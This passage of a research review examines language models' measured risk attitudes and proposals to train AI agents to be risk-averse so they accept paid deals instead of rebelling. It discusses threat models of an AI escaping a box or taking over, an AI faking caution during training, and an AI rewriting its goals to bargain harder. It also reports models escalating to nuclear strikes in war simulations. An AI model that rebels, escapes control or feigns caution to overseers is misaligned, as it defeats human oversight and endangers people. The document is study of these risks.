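Claude Opus 5.5 has no measured certainty equivalent, because it refused too many of the questions. A refusal does not show which option a model would take if it had to choose, although Mikaelson and colleagues describe the refusals as extreme risk aversion. The refusal rate also depended on how the question was worded. In the autonomy scenario, it was 89 percent when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the fixed amount came first.

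### Twelve risk-averse models

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models and found all of them risk-averse. Each question described two investment portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The model had to answer with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read the scores the model gave each letter before it answered. For the other five, they estimated the same preferences from repeated answers.

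They assumed that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where β is zero for a risk-neutral model and positive for a risk-averse one. The estimates ran from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.011 for Ministral 3 (8B). Suppose a portfolio returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. To accept a standard deviation of 35 instead, Qwen 3 (8B) would want an expected return of about 11.1 percent and Ministral 3 (8B) about 15.2 percent.

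The models ranked portfolios fairly consistently and always favored a portfolio with both a higher return and less risk. But how cautious they were depended on the prompt. Buchanan and Foster reworded the question for the seven open models. Putting the same facts in a compact list cut the risk-aversion estimate for Llama 3.1 (8B) from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is almost risk-neutral. The estimate for Gemma 4 (31B) hardly changed, and all the estimates stayed above zero.

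The order of the options also influenced close decisions. When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, the open models chose it wherever it appeared. When the higher return came with more risk, they chose the same position after the portfolios were swapped, and therefore the other portfolio, in 14 percent of cases. This rose to 42 percent when the two portfolios were designed to be equally attractive. An agent offered exactly its reservation share also faces two equally attractive options, so its choice could depend on whether the prompt lists the deal or the war first.

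These results conflict less with those of Mikaelson and colleagues than they first appear to. Most of the twelve models are small or older, including GPT-4o, which was also very cautious in the Rethink Priorities tests. None of the twelve used an extended reasoning mode, and they do not include GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, two of the models closest to risk neutrality in the other study.

The financial subject matter probably also contributes to the models' caution. The portfolio task states each option's expected return, so a risk-neutral investor could pick the higher one without doing any arithmetic. The models accepted a lower expected return, so difficulty with arithmetic cannot explain their caution. Models are trained on a great deal of financial advice, which usually treats a high standard deviation as a drawback. Even GPT-5.6 was cautious in the pension scenario, which supports this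 explanation.

Both studies tested Qwen 3 (8B). It was risk-averse over portfolios, but when playing for itself in the token game it scored 9.50, the same as a risk-neutral model. Since the model is the same, this difference must come from the tests.

Requiring an instant answer seems less important. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the open models explain their reasoning first, two became less cautious and two more cautious, but none became risk-neutral. The clearest test would be to give GPT-5.6 the portfolio questions.

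### Does each model have its own attitude to risk?

Although a model's caution depends so much on the question, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found evidence of a general attitude to risk in most of the models they tested. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone near obstacles in wind, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. In each task, the model first rated the danger and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to bold.

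Asking for the danger rating first separates two reasons for boldness. A pilot may fly close to a building because he thinks the wind is weak, or he may know it is strong and fly close anyway. Sun and colleagues compared how boldly models acted at the same level of perceived danger.

The six models ranked in the same order of boldness in the medical and financial tasks, which would happen by chance once in 720 times. In the drone task, Grok 4 was the boldest of the six, after being the most cautious in the other two. The other five models kept the same order in all three tasks. When Grok 4 is included, the agreement between the drone task and the others is weak enough to be due to chance, so the evidence for a general risk attitude depends partly on excluding Grok 4.

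A stable order of models by risk tolerance is compatible with the shifting levels in the other studies. Two models could both become more cautious as the stakes rise while one remains bolder than the other. The level matters more than the order for bargaining, because it determines whether any split will satisfy both sides.

The measure also differs from the curvature of a utility function. A model might act cautiously at a given danger rating because it is risk-averse, because it treats a crash as especially bad, or because it uses the rating scale differently. Two models that both rate a situation as moderately dangerous may assign different probabilities to a crash.

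Sun and colleagues also found that the models' risk attitudes covered a narrower range than people's. Rival AI agents might therefore have more similar risk attitudes than rival human leaders do, so one side's caution would less often offset the other's boldness.

### Simulated crises

Simulated conflicts are more directly about war, but they reveal less about risk attitudes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

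The models escalated readily. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. Payne also cites an earlier comparison in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

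A fixed attitude to risk cannot explain GPT-5.2's behavior. On an escalation scale where full nuclear war is 1,000, its typical peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. It lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

A deadline can make even a cautious leader gamble. Suppose a leader is certain to lose on the final turn unless they launch a nuclear strike, which has a 10 percent chance of bringing victory and a 90 percent chance of causing nuclear war. If the leader thinks nuclear war is no worse than losing, striking is the better choice whatever their attitude to risk, but a leader who thinks it is far worse would accept defeat. We can't tell from the simulation how bad a model considers a nuclear war in which nobody dies. Goemans and Fey's losing leaders similarly gamble because they would lose office after a poor peace anyway.

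The instructions also gave one of the two superpowers a risk-tolerant leadership, so a bold move by that side may reflect the assigned role rather than the model's own risk attitude. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the story. Beliefs about the opponent mattered as well. In two games, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to hold back because it had done so before, and GPT-5.2 then struck.

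Some of the worst outcomes were accidents, because the simulation had a small probability of replacing a leader's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war this way twice, once after choosing a final nuclear warning and once after choosing an expanded nuclear campaign. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so in one game.

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a much simpler conflict, in which each player either attacks or does nothing and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, a player's possible outcomes are attacking alone, peace, a mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other player attacks. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 320 games, 80 in each of four versions.

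| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
| Three players | 81% |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can exchange messages | 43% |

Attacking can be the cautious choice, because a player who attacks can never suffer the worst outcome. These figures therefore don't necessarily show a taste for risk. Many of the models' private explanations for attacking gave a precautionary reason, which was to strike before the other player could.

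Behavior in the version with a known end is even weaker evidence about risk attitudes. In the final round, attacking gives a player a better result whatever the other player does, so it is the best choice for any attitude to risk. Players who foresee this have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Messages, by contrast, probably prevented wars by changing what the players expected of each other.

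Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without putting numbers on them, so we can't calculate how much risk a player accepted by attacking or by waiting. The players also had nothing to divide, so the game has no bargaining range. We can't measure a reservation share from either simulation.

### From gambles to reservation shares

The token gambles are easier to translate into a bargaining range, since a war at even odds is also a gamble for a whole prize. Suppose two copies of GPT-4.1 dispute a prize, fighting costs nothing, and each treats the prize as it treated the 20 tokens. Each would accept as little as 38 percent of the prize, so the bargaining range would run from 38 to 62 percent. Two copies of GPT-5.6 would each accept no less than about half, which leaves almost no range.

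The table adds a cost of fighting. It uses the utility function x<sup>r</sup>, with r = 0.71 for GPT-4.1, chosen to match its certainty equivalent, and r = 1 for GPT-5.6.

| Cost to each side, in utility | Width of the range: two copies of GPT-4.1 | Width of the range: two copies of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

If the trend in the token game carried over to conflict, newer models would have less room for a deal than older ones, especially when the cost of fighting is low. But the test is too coarse to show how much room they would have at low costs. GPT-5.6 switched between 9 and 10 tokens, which fits any r from about 0.87 to 1. At a cost of 0.01, the bargaining range would be 0.12 wide if r is 0.87, but only 0.02 wide if r is 1.

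All the gambles in the Rethink Priorities tests also had even odds. An AI deciding whether to rebel might face a 5 percent chance of success, and people often treat such small chances differently from even ones. The stakes were all hypothetical and mostly small. A model may also recognize that a test is artificial and answer differently because of it.

Mikaelson and colleagues leave to future work whether a model's choices between lotteries predict how it acts as an agent, and they cite evidence that models' stated preferences are only weakly related to their behavior. A more direct test would give the same models the lotteries and then have them negotiate over a divisible prize, with stated odds and costs of fighting. Researchers could then compare the smallest shares the models accepted with those their lottery choices predict.

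## Can AI agents be trained to be risk-averse, and would that widen the range?

Training can make language models more risk-averse, but not yet reliably. Small models trained to be cautious in gambles over modest sums also became more cautious when the sums were astronomically large, though even the best still took the risky option about 30 percent of the time. A reliably risk-averse AI would settle for a tiny share of the prize, which would make the bargaining range much wider. It would still fight if it were more confident of winning than of the other side keeping its promises, and rivals could exploit its caution.

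### The proposal

The idea is older than modern language models. In 2010 Shulman suggested that if nobody could build robustly safe AI, developers could fall back on building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and could commit to making cooperation nearly as good for an AI as victory. The following year, in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman argued that almost all goals make an AI somewhat risk-averse over resources, and that developers could design AI systems to be more so. Early AI systems may not understand human values well enough to adopt them, but a risk-averse AI would have a reason to accept a credible offer whatever its goal was.

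Salamon, who presented this joint work, imagined an AI deciding whether to escape from a box. If it tries, it has an 80 percent chance of taking over the universe and a 20 percent chance that humans will catch it and shut it down. A risk-neutral AI would want more than 80 percent of the universe as a reward for cooperating instead, but a cautious one might accept something small. Salamon warned that humans might break their promise, and that a very powerful AI would be more likely to escape than to receive its reward. Salamon therefore recommended the approach only as an extra safety measure.

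The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill turned the idea into a training target in *Risk-Averse AIs*, published in June 2026. They recommend CARA, the bounded utility function under which an agent's caution does not change with its wealth, and use a = 0.01 per dollar as their main example. The AI they describe can rebel, with a 50 percent chance of gaining everything and a 50 percent chance of ending up with nothing. It can also cooperate in return for x dollars, but it thinks there is only a 51 percent chance that humans will pay.

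Gaining everything has a utility of almost 1, so rebellion is worth about 0.5. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e<sup>−0.01x</sup>), which is more than 0.5 when

x > 100 × ln(0.51/0.01) ≈ 393.

An offer with a present value of $394 is therefore enough to get the AI to cooperate. For an AI that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, that equals about 10 cents a day, paid indefinitely. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying far more, in case developers have misjudged how cautious or trusting the AI is, and because future AI systems may have moral claims of their own.

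### How far the reservation share falls

If the AI puts its chance of winning at p and the chance that humans will pay at q, the general condition is

x > (1/a) × ln(q/(q − p)).

A risk-neutral AI needs an offer of more than p/q of everything. The table compares the two when p is 50 percent and also includes a CARA agent that is 10,000 times less cautious.

| Chance that humans will pay | Minimum offer: risk-neutral | Minimum offer: CARA, a = 0.01 | Minimum offer: CARA, a = 0.000001 |
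|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% of everything | $69 | $693,000 |
| 90% | 56% of everything | $81 | $811,000 |
| 60% | 83% of everything | $179 | $1.8 million |
| 51% | 98% of everything | $393 | $3.9 million |
| 50% or less | no offer is enough | no offer is enough | no offer is enough |

Even if everything were worth only $1 trillion, $394 would be about one part in 2.5 billion of the total. At 51 percent trust, this kind of caution lowers the AI's reservation share from 98 percent to almost zero.

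The effect on the bargaining range depends on what humans would concede. Suppose they are risk-neutral and war would cost them 0.1, so they would give up at most 60 percent. If the AI is risk-neutral, has no cost of fighting and is certain that humans will pay, the range runs from 50 to 60 percent. The range disappears if the AI thinks the chance of payment is below 83 percent. With the CARA AI, the range runs from almost zero to 60 percent whenever the AI thinks that chance is clearly above 50 percent, so risk aversion also reduces how much trust a deal needs.

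The same arithmetic applies to smaller concessions, such as doing a task that would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50 to 49 percent. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that a risk-neutral AI would want almost 2 percent of the universe to do this, while the CARA AI would do it for $1.99. Humans could therefore buy small reductions in such an AI's power long before it could win a war.

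Too much caution can make an AI less willing to cooperate. If an AI could either steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success or cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394, it would cooperate with a = 0.01 but steal with a = 0.1. A wide range of risk aversion would still work, since even the least cautious AI in the table would cooperate for about $1,000 a day, which may be much less than the value of its work.

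### Ways to train it

Thornley and MacAskill suggest that a company could describe its AI as risk-averse in the document that sets out how the AI should behave, or reward cautious answers to hypothetical choices. They also propose paying AI systems real money during training and letting them spend it, subject to safety checks. An AI that learned caution only over points in a game might still be risk-neutral about everything else it wanted. Money is useful for almost any goal, so they conjecture that learning caution over money would also change the AI's attitude to risk in pursuing its final goals.

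Their most ambitious method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, pays the AI according to the rewards it earns in ordinary training. For example, a reward of 1 could earn it $51 and a reward of 2 could earn it $161. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 and no savings gets utilities of 0.4 and 0.8 from these sums, so doubling the reward doubles its utility. Any training that raises the AI's average reward then also moves its behaviour towards that of the CARA agent. But an AI that cared only about reward and ignored the money would behave identically, so nobody could tell from its training record which motive it had learned.

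Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic about training AI agents to be risk-averse because risk aversion is simple to define and grade. They cite work by Betley and colleagues in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. Ordinary training may also increase risk aversion. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. But GPT-5.6 was still nearly risk-neutral over tokens.

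### Does caution carry over to larger stakes?

Developers can afford to train an AI on real gambles only when the stakes are small, but its caution matters most when it could take everything. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution learned at small stakes carries over to large ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, which they described as proxies for vast resources. In each choice, a CARA agent with a = 0.01 would pick a "Cooperate" option with a better chance of a smaller prize.

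| Method | What it does | "Cooperate" choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2% |
| Activation steering | Adds a pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs | 39% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Trains on pairs of answers, favouring the cautious one | 52% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains on worked examples of cautious answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | Does the same, but includes options that are exactly tied | about 70% |

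Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta. The increase from 2 to 70 percent is large, and the stakes were far beyond anything in the training data. But a model that cooperates 70 percent of the time is unsafe if it gets many chances to rebel. If its choices were independent, it would pass up ten chances in a row only about 3 percent of the time.

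Recognising cautious reasoning was much easier than acting on it. A version of the model trained separately to grade answers scored cautious reasoning above reckless or overcautious reasoning 99.6 percent of the time. Such a grader could help train other models.

Steering is the weakest method in the table, but researchers are still improving it. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the added pattern by matching a model's internal activity to its own choices. This gave more control over the model's behaviour than deriving the pattern from contrasting prompts.

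### Training a cautious character

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing a cautious character to models instead of showing them solved gambles. They wrote twelve versions of a short first-person description, which included the CARA formula and lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They used two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and two Google Gemma models, with 12 and 31 billion.

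Each model answered open-ended questions about decisions without seeing the description. A frozen copy of the model, which was given the description, calculated how likely it was to write each word of the answer. Training then moved the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. The 960 questions covered subjects such as personal finance and the allocation of computing power. None offered a choice between two gambles with stated odds, so the standard test gambles were a new format for these models.

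All four models chose cautiously when they could see the description, but they differed in how cautious they remained without it. On the standard gambles, the Gemma models nearly matched the copies that could see the description. The Qwen models started out more cautious but improved less and soon levelled off. The Gemma models improved late, after more than about 2 million tokens of training, so a short experiment could have missed the improvement.

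The order reversed when Dhoot and colleagues changed the test format. They put the decision inside a larger task, asked the model to act through a software tool, replaced numerical odds with words, or let it divide a budget freely. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for versions trained on solved gambles. On Gemma, training on solved gambles worked at least as well as character training. The Qwen figures somewhat overstate how well character training works, because they come from the best of twelve descriptions.

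When the questions no longer listed options, models that had learned from solved gambles often repeated the template of their training answers and staked the whole budget on the gamble. They had partly learned how to answer one kind of question. The larger Gemma model, by contrast, stopped calculating and was too cautious in every choice close to the point where a CARA agent would switch.

In all four models, statements about what the model is like worked better than rules for particular situations. Adding worked examples to the description usually made the results worse. General ability hardly changed.

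The main side effect was a stronger preference for immediate reward, which appeared in all four models. This could make some deals harder to reach. If humans promise to pay in five years, the $394 offer has to grow to about $633 for an AI that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, and to about $3,000 for one that discounts it at 50 percent. Impatience would also weaken agreements that depend on future benefits, such as repeated lotteries. But Salamon suggested impatience as a separate safety measure, since an AI that cares only about the next second's reward has no reason to plan an escape.

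### When a cautious AI would still fight

Even perfect CARA training won't prevent rebellion once the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. Suppose humans have convinced an AI that they are 95 percent likely to pay. As its chance of winning rises from 50 to 90 percent, the smallest offer a risk-neutral AI would accept rises from 53 to 95 percent of everything, while the smallest a CARA AI would accept rises from $75 to $294. Humans would lose very little by letting the CARA AI grow stronger, so they would have much less reason to attack it first. But once its chance of winning passes 95 percent, no offer will stop it from rebelling. Humans who expected this would still have a motive for preventive war.

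Thornley and MacAskill accept that payment would not restrain an extremely powerful AI. They hope to make deals with weaker systems first and use those systems' work to make later ones safe. A weaker AI would have reason to doubt that a rebellion would succeed, because an apparent opportunity to rebel might be a test.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that making AI systems risk-averse would remove useful warnings, because they would rebel only when nobody could stop them. MacAskill replied that an AI could provide a similar warning, without the damage of a rebellion, by revealing its misalignment in exchange for payment. That works for an AI that really is cautious, but a risk-neutral AI that had faked caution during training would have no reason to reveal its misalignment for a small payment.

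A real conflict also differs from the tests because most test questions state the odds, while an AI considering rebellion would have to estimate them. Thornley and MacAskill write that an AI might be risk-averse at the roulette table, where the odds are clear, but not when it considers rebelling. Their payment method could train caution in settings with unclear odds, but nobody can safely train an AI on a real chance to take over.

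A cautious AI could also rebel to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an outcome that would be terrible by the AI's own standards, and only a successful rebellion would prevent it entirely. Thornley and MacAskill point out that the AI may still prefer payment if it can use the money to soften the catastrophe. With the same odds as before, rebellion leaves a 10 percent chance of an unsoftened catastrophe, while cooperation leaves a 9.8 percent chance. But if the money could not soften the catastrophe, cooperation would leave the full 20 percent chance, so the AI's caution would lead it to rebel.

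### Why rivals might build bolder agents

A low reservation share makes peace easier to reach, but it also lets a rival demand more. With even odds, no cost of fighting and full trust, the CARA AI would accept $69 of a $1 million prize, and a rival that knew this could keep the rest. Developers whose agents bargain with each other may therefore each prefer a less risk-averse agent.

The next table is an illustration with invented chances of war. Two developers each build either a cautious agent with r = 0.5 or a risk-neutral (bold) one. Each side is equally likely to win a war, and fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Each developer values a share of the prize in proportion to its size. The agents settle in the middle of the bargaining range, which gives a bold agent 62 percent against a cautious one and two agents of the same type half each. The chance of war is zero if both agents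 are cautious, 5 percent if one is bold and 20 percent if both are.

| A's agent | B's agent | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bold | Cautious | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Cautious | Bold | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Bold | Bold | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each developer gains by building a bold agent, whatever the other does. They end up with 0.48 each, although both would have had 0.50 with cautious agents. If war were worse, worth −0.5 to each developer instead of 0.4, a developer facing a bold agent would do better with a cautious agent (0.34) than with a bold one (0.30). Each would then want to be the only one with a bold agent.

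The gain also depends on the rival knowing that the agent is bold. Otherwise the rival has no reason to offer more, and the agent's boldness only makes war more likely.

An AI might make itself bolder for the same reason. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI could have a motive to change its own goals so that it can bargain, threaten and resist blackmail more effectively. They add that for this to work, others would have to be able to observe the new goals at least partly.

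Thornley and MacAskill expect an agent with CARA preferences to keep them after reflecting on them. They admit that choosing a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe looks unwise. But a CARA agent's choices are consistent, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. It also has no reason to join its copies in a policy of gambling in the hope that their wins and losses will even out.

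This answers the worry that the AI would find its preferences irrational, but not the worry that it would find them a handicap in bargaining. Paying the AI generously would help with the second worry. A CARA AI that receives a sure $69 has a utility of 0.50 and could nearly double it by becoming a tougher bargainer. With a sure $800, its utility is already 0.9997, so it has almost nothing to gain.

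Outsiders could also try to hire a cautious AI. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would care more about whether an offer was credible than about its size. If it thinks its developer is 51 percent likely to pay $394 and an outsider is at most 50 percent likely to pay, it will stay with the developer even if the outsider offers the whole universe. They expect developers to earn more trust through public commitments and a record of payment. But if the AI thought a rival state was 60 percent likely to pay, that state could hire it for $190, and the developer could not win it back with any offer the AI considered only 51 percent credible.

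A developer who builds a bold agent to face a rival would have to offer that agent far more than it would offer a cautious one to keep it from rebelling. But developers may be able to avoid this trade-off. Thornley and MacAskill note that hedge funds pay cautious traders in ways that make them take more risk with the fund's money. A developer could likewise pay its CARA negotiator $51 for winning half the prize, $161 for winning all of it and nothing for losing. The negotiator would then value half the prize as much as an even chance of the whole, just as a risk-neutral agent would. If both developers did this, they could still cheaply keep their agents from rebelling, but the bargaining range between them would be as narrow as if both had built risk-neutral agents.
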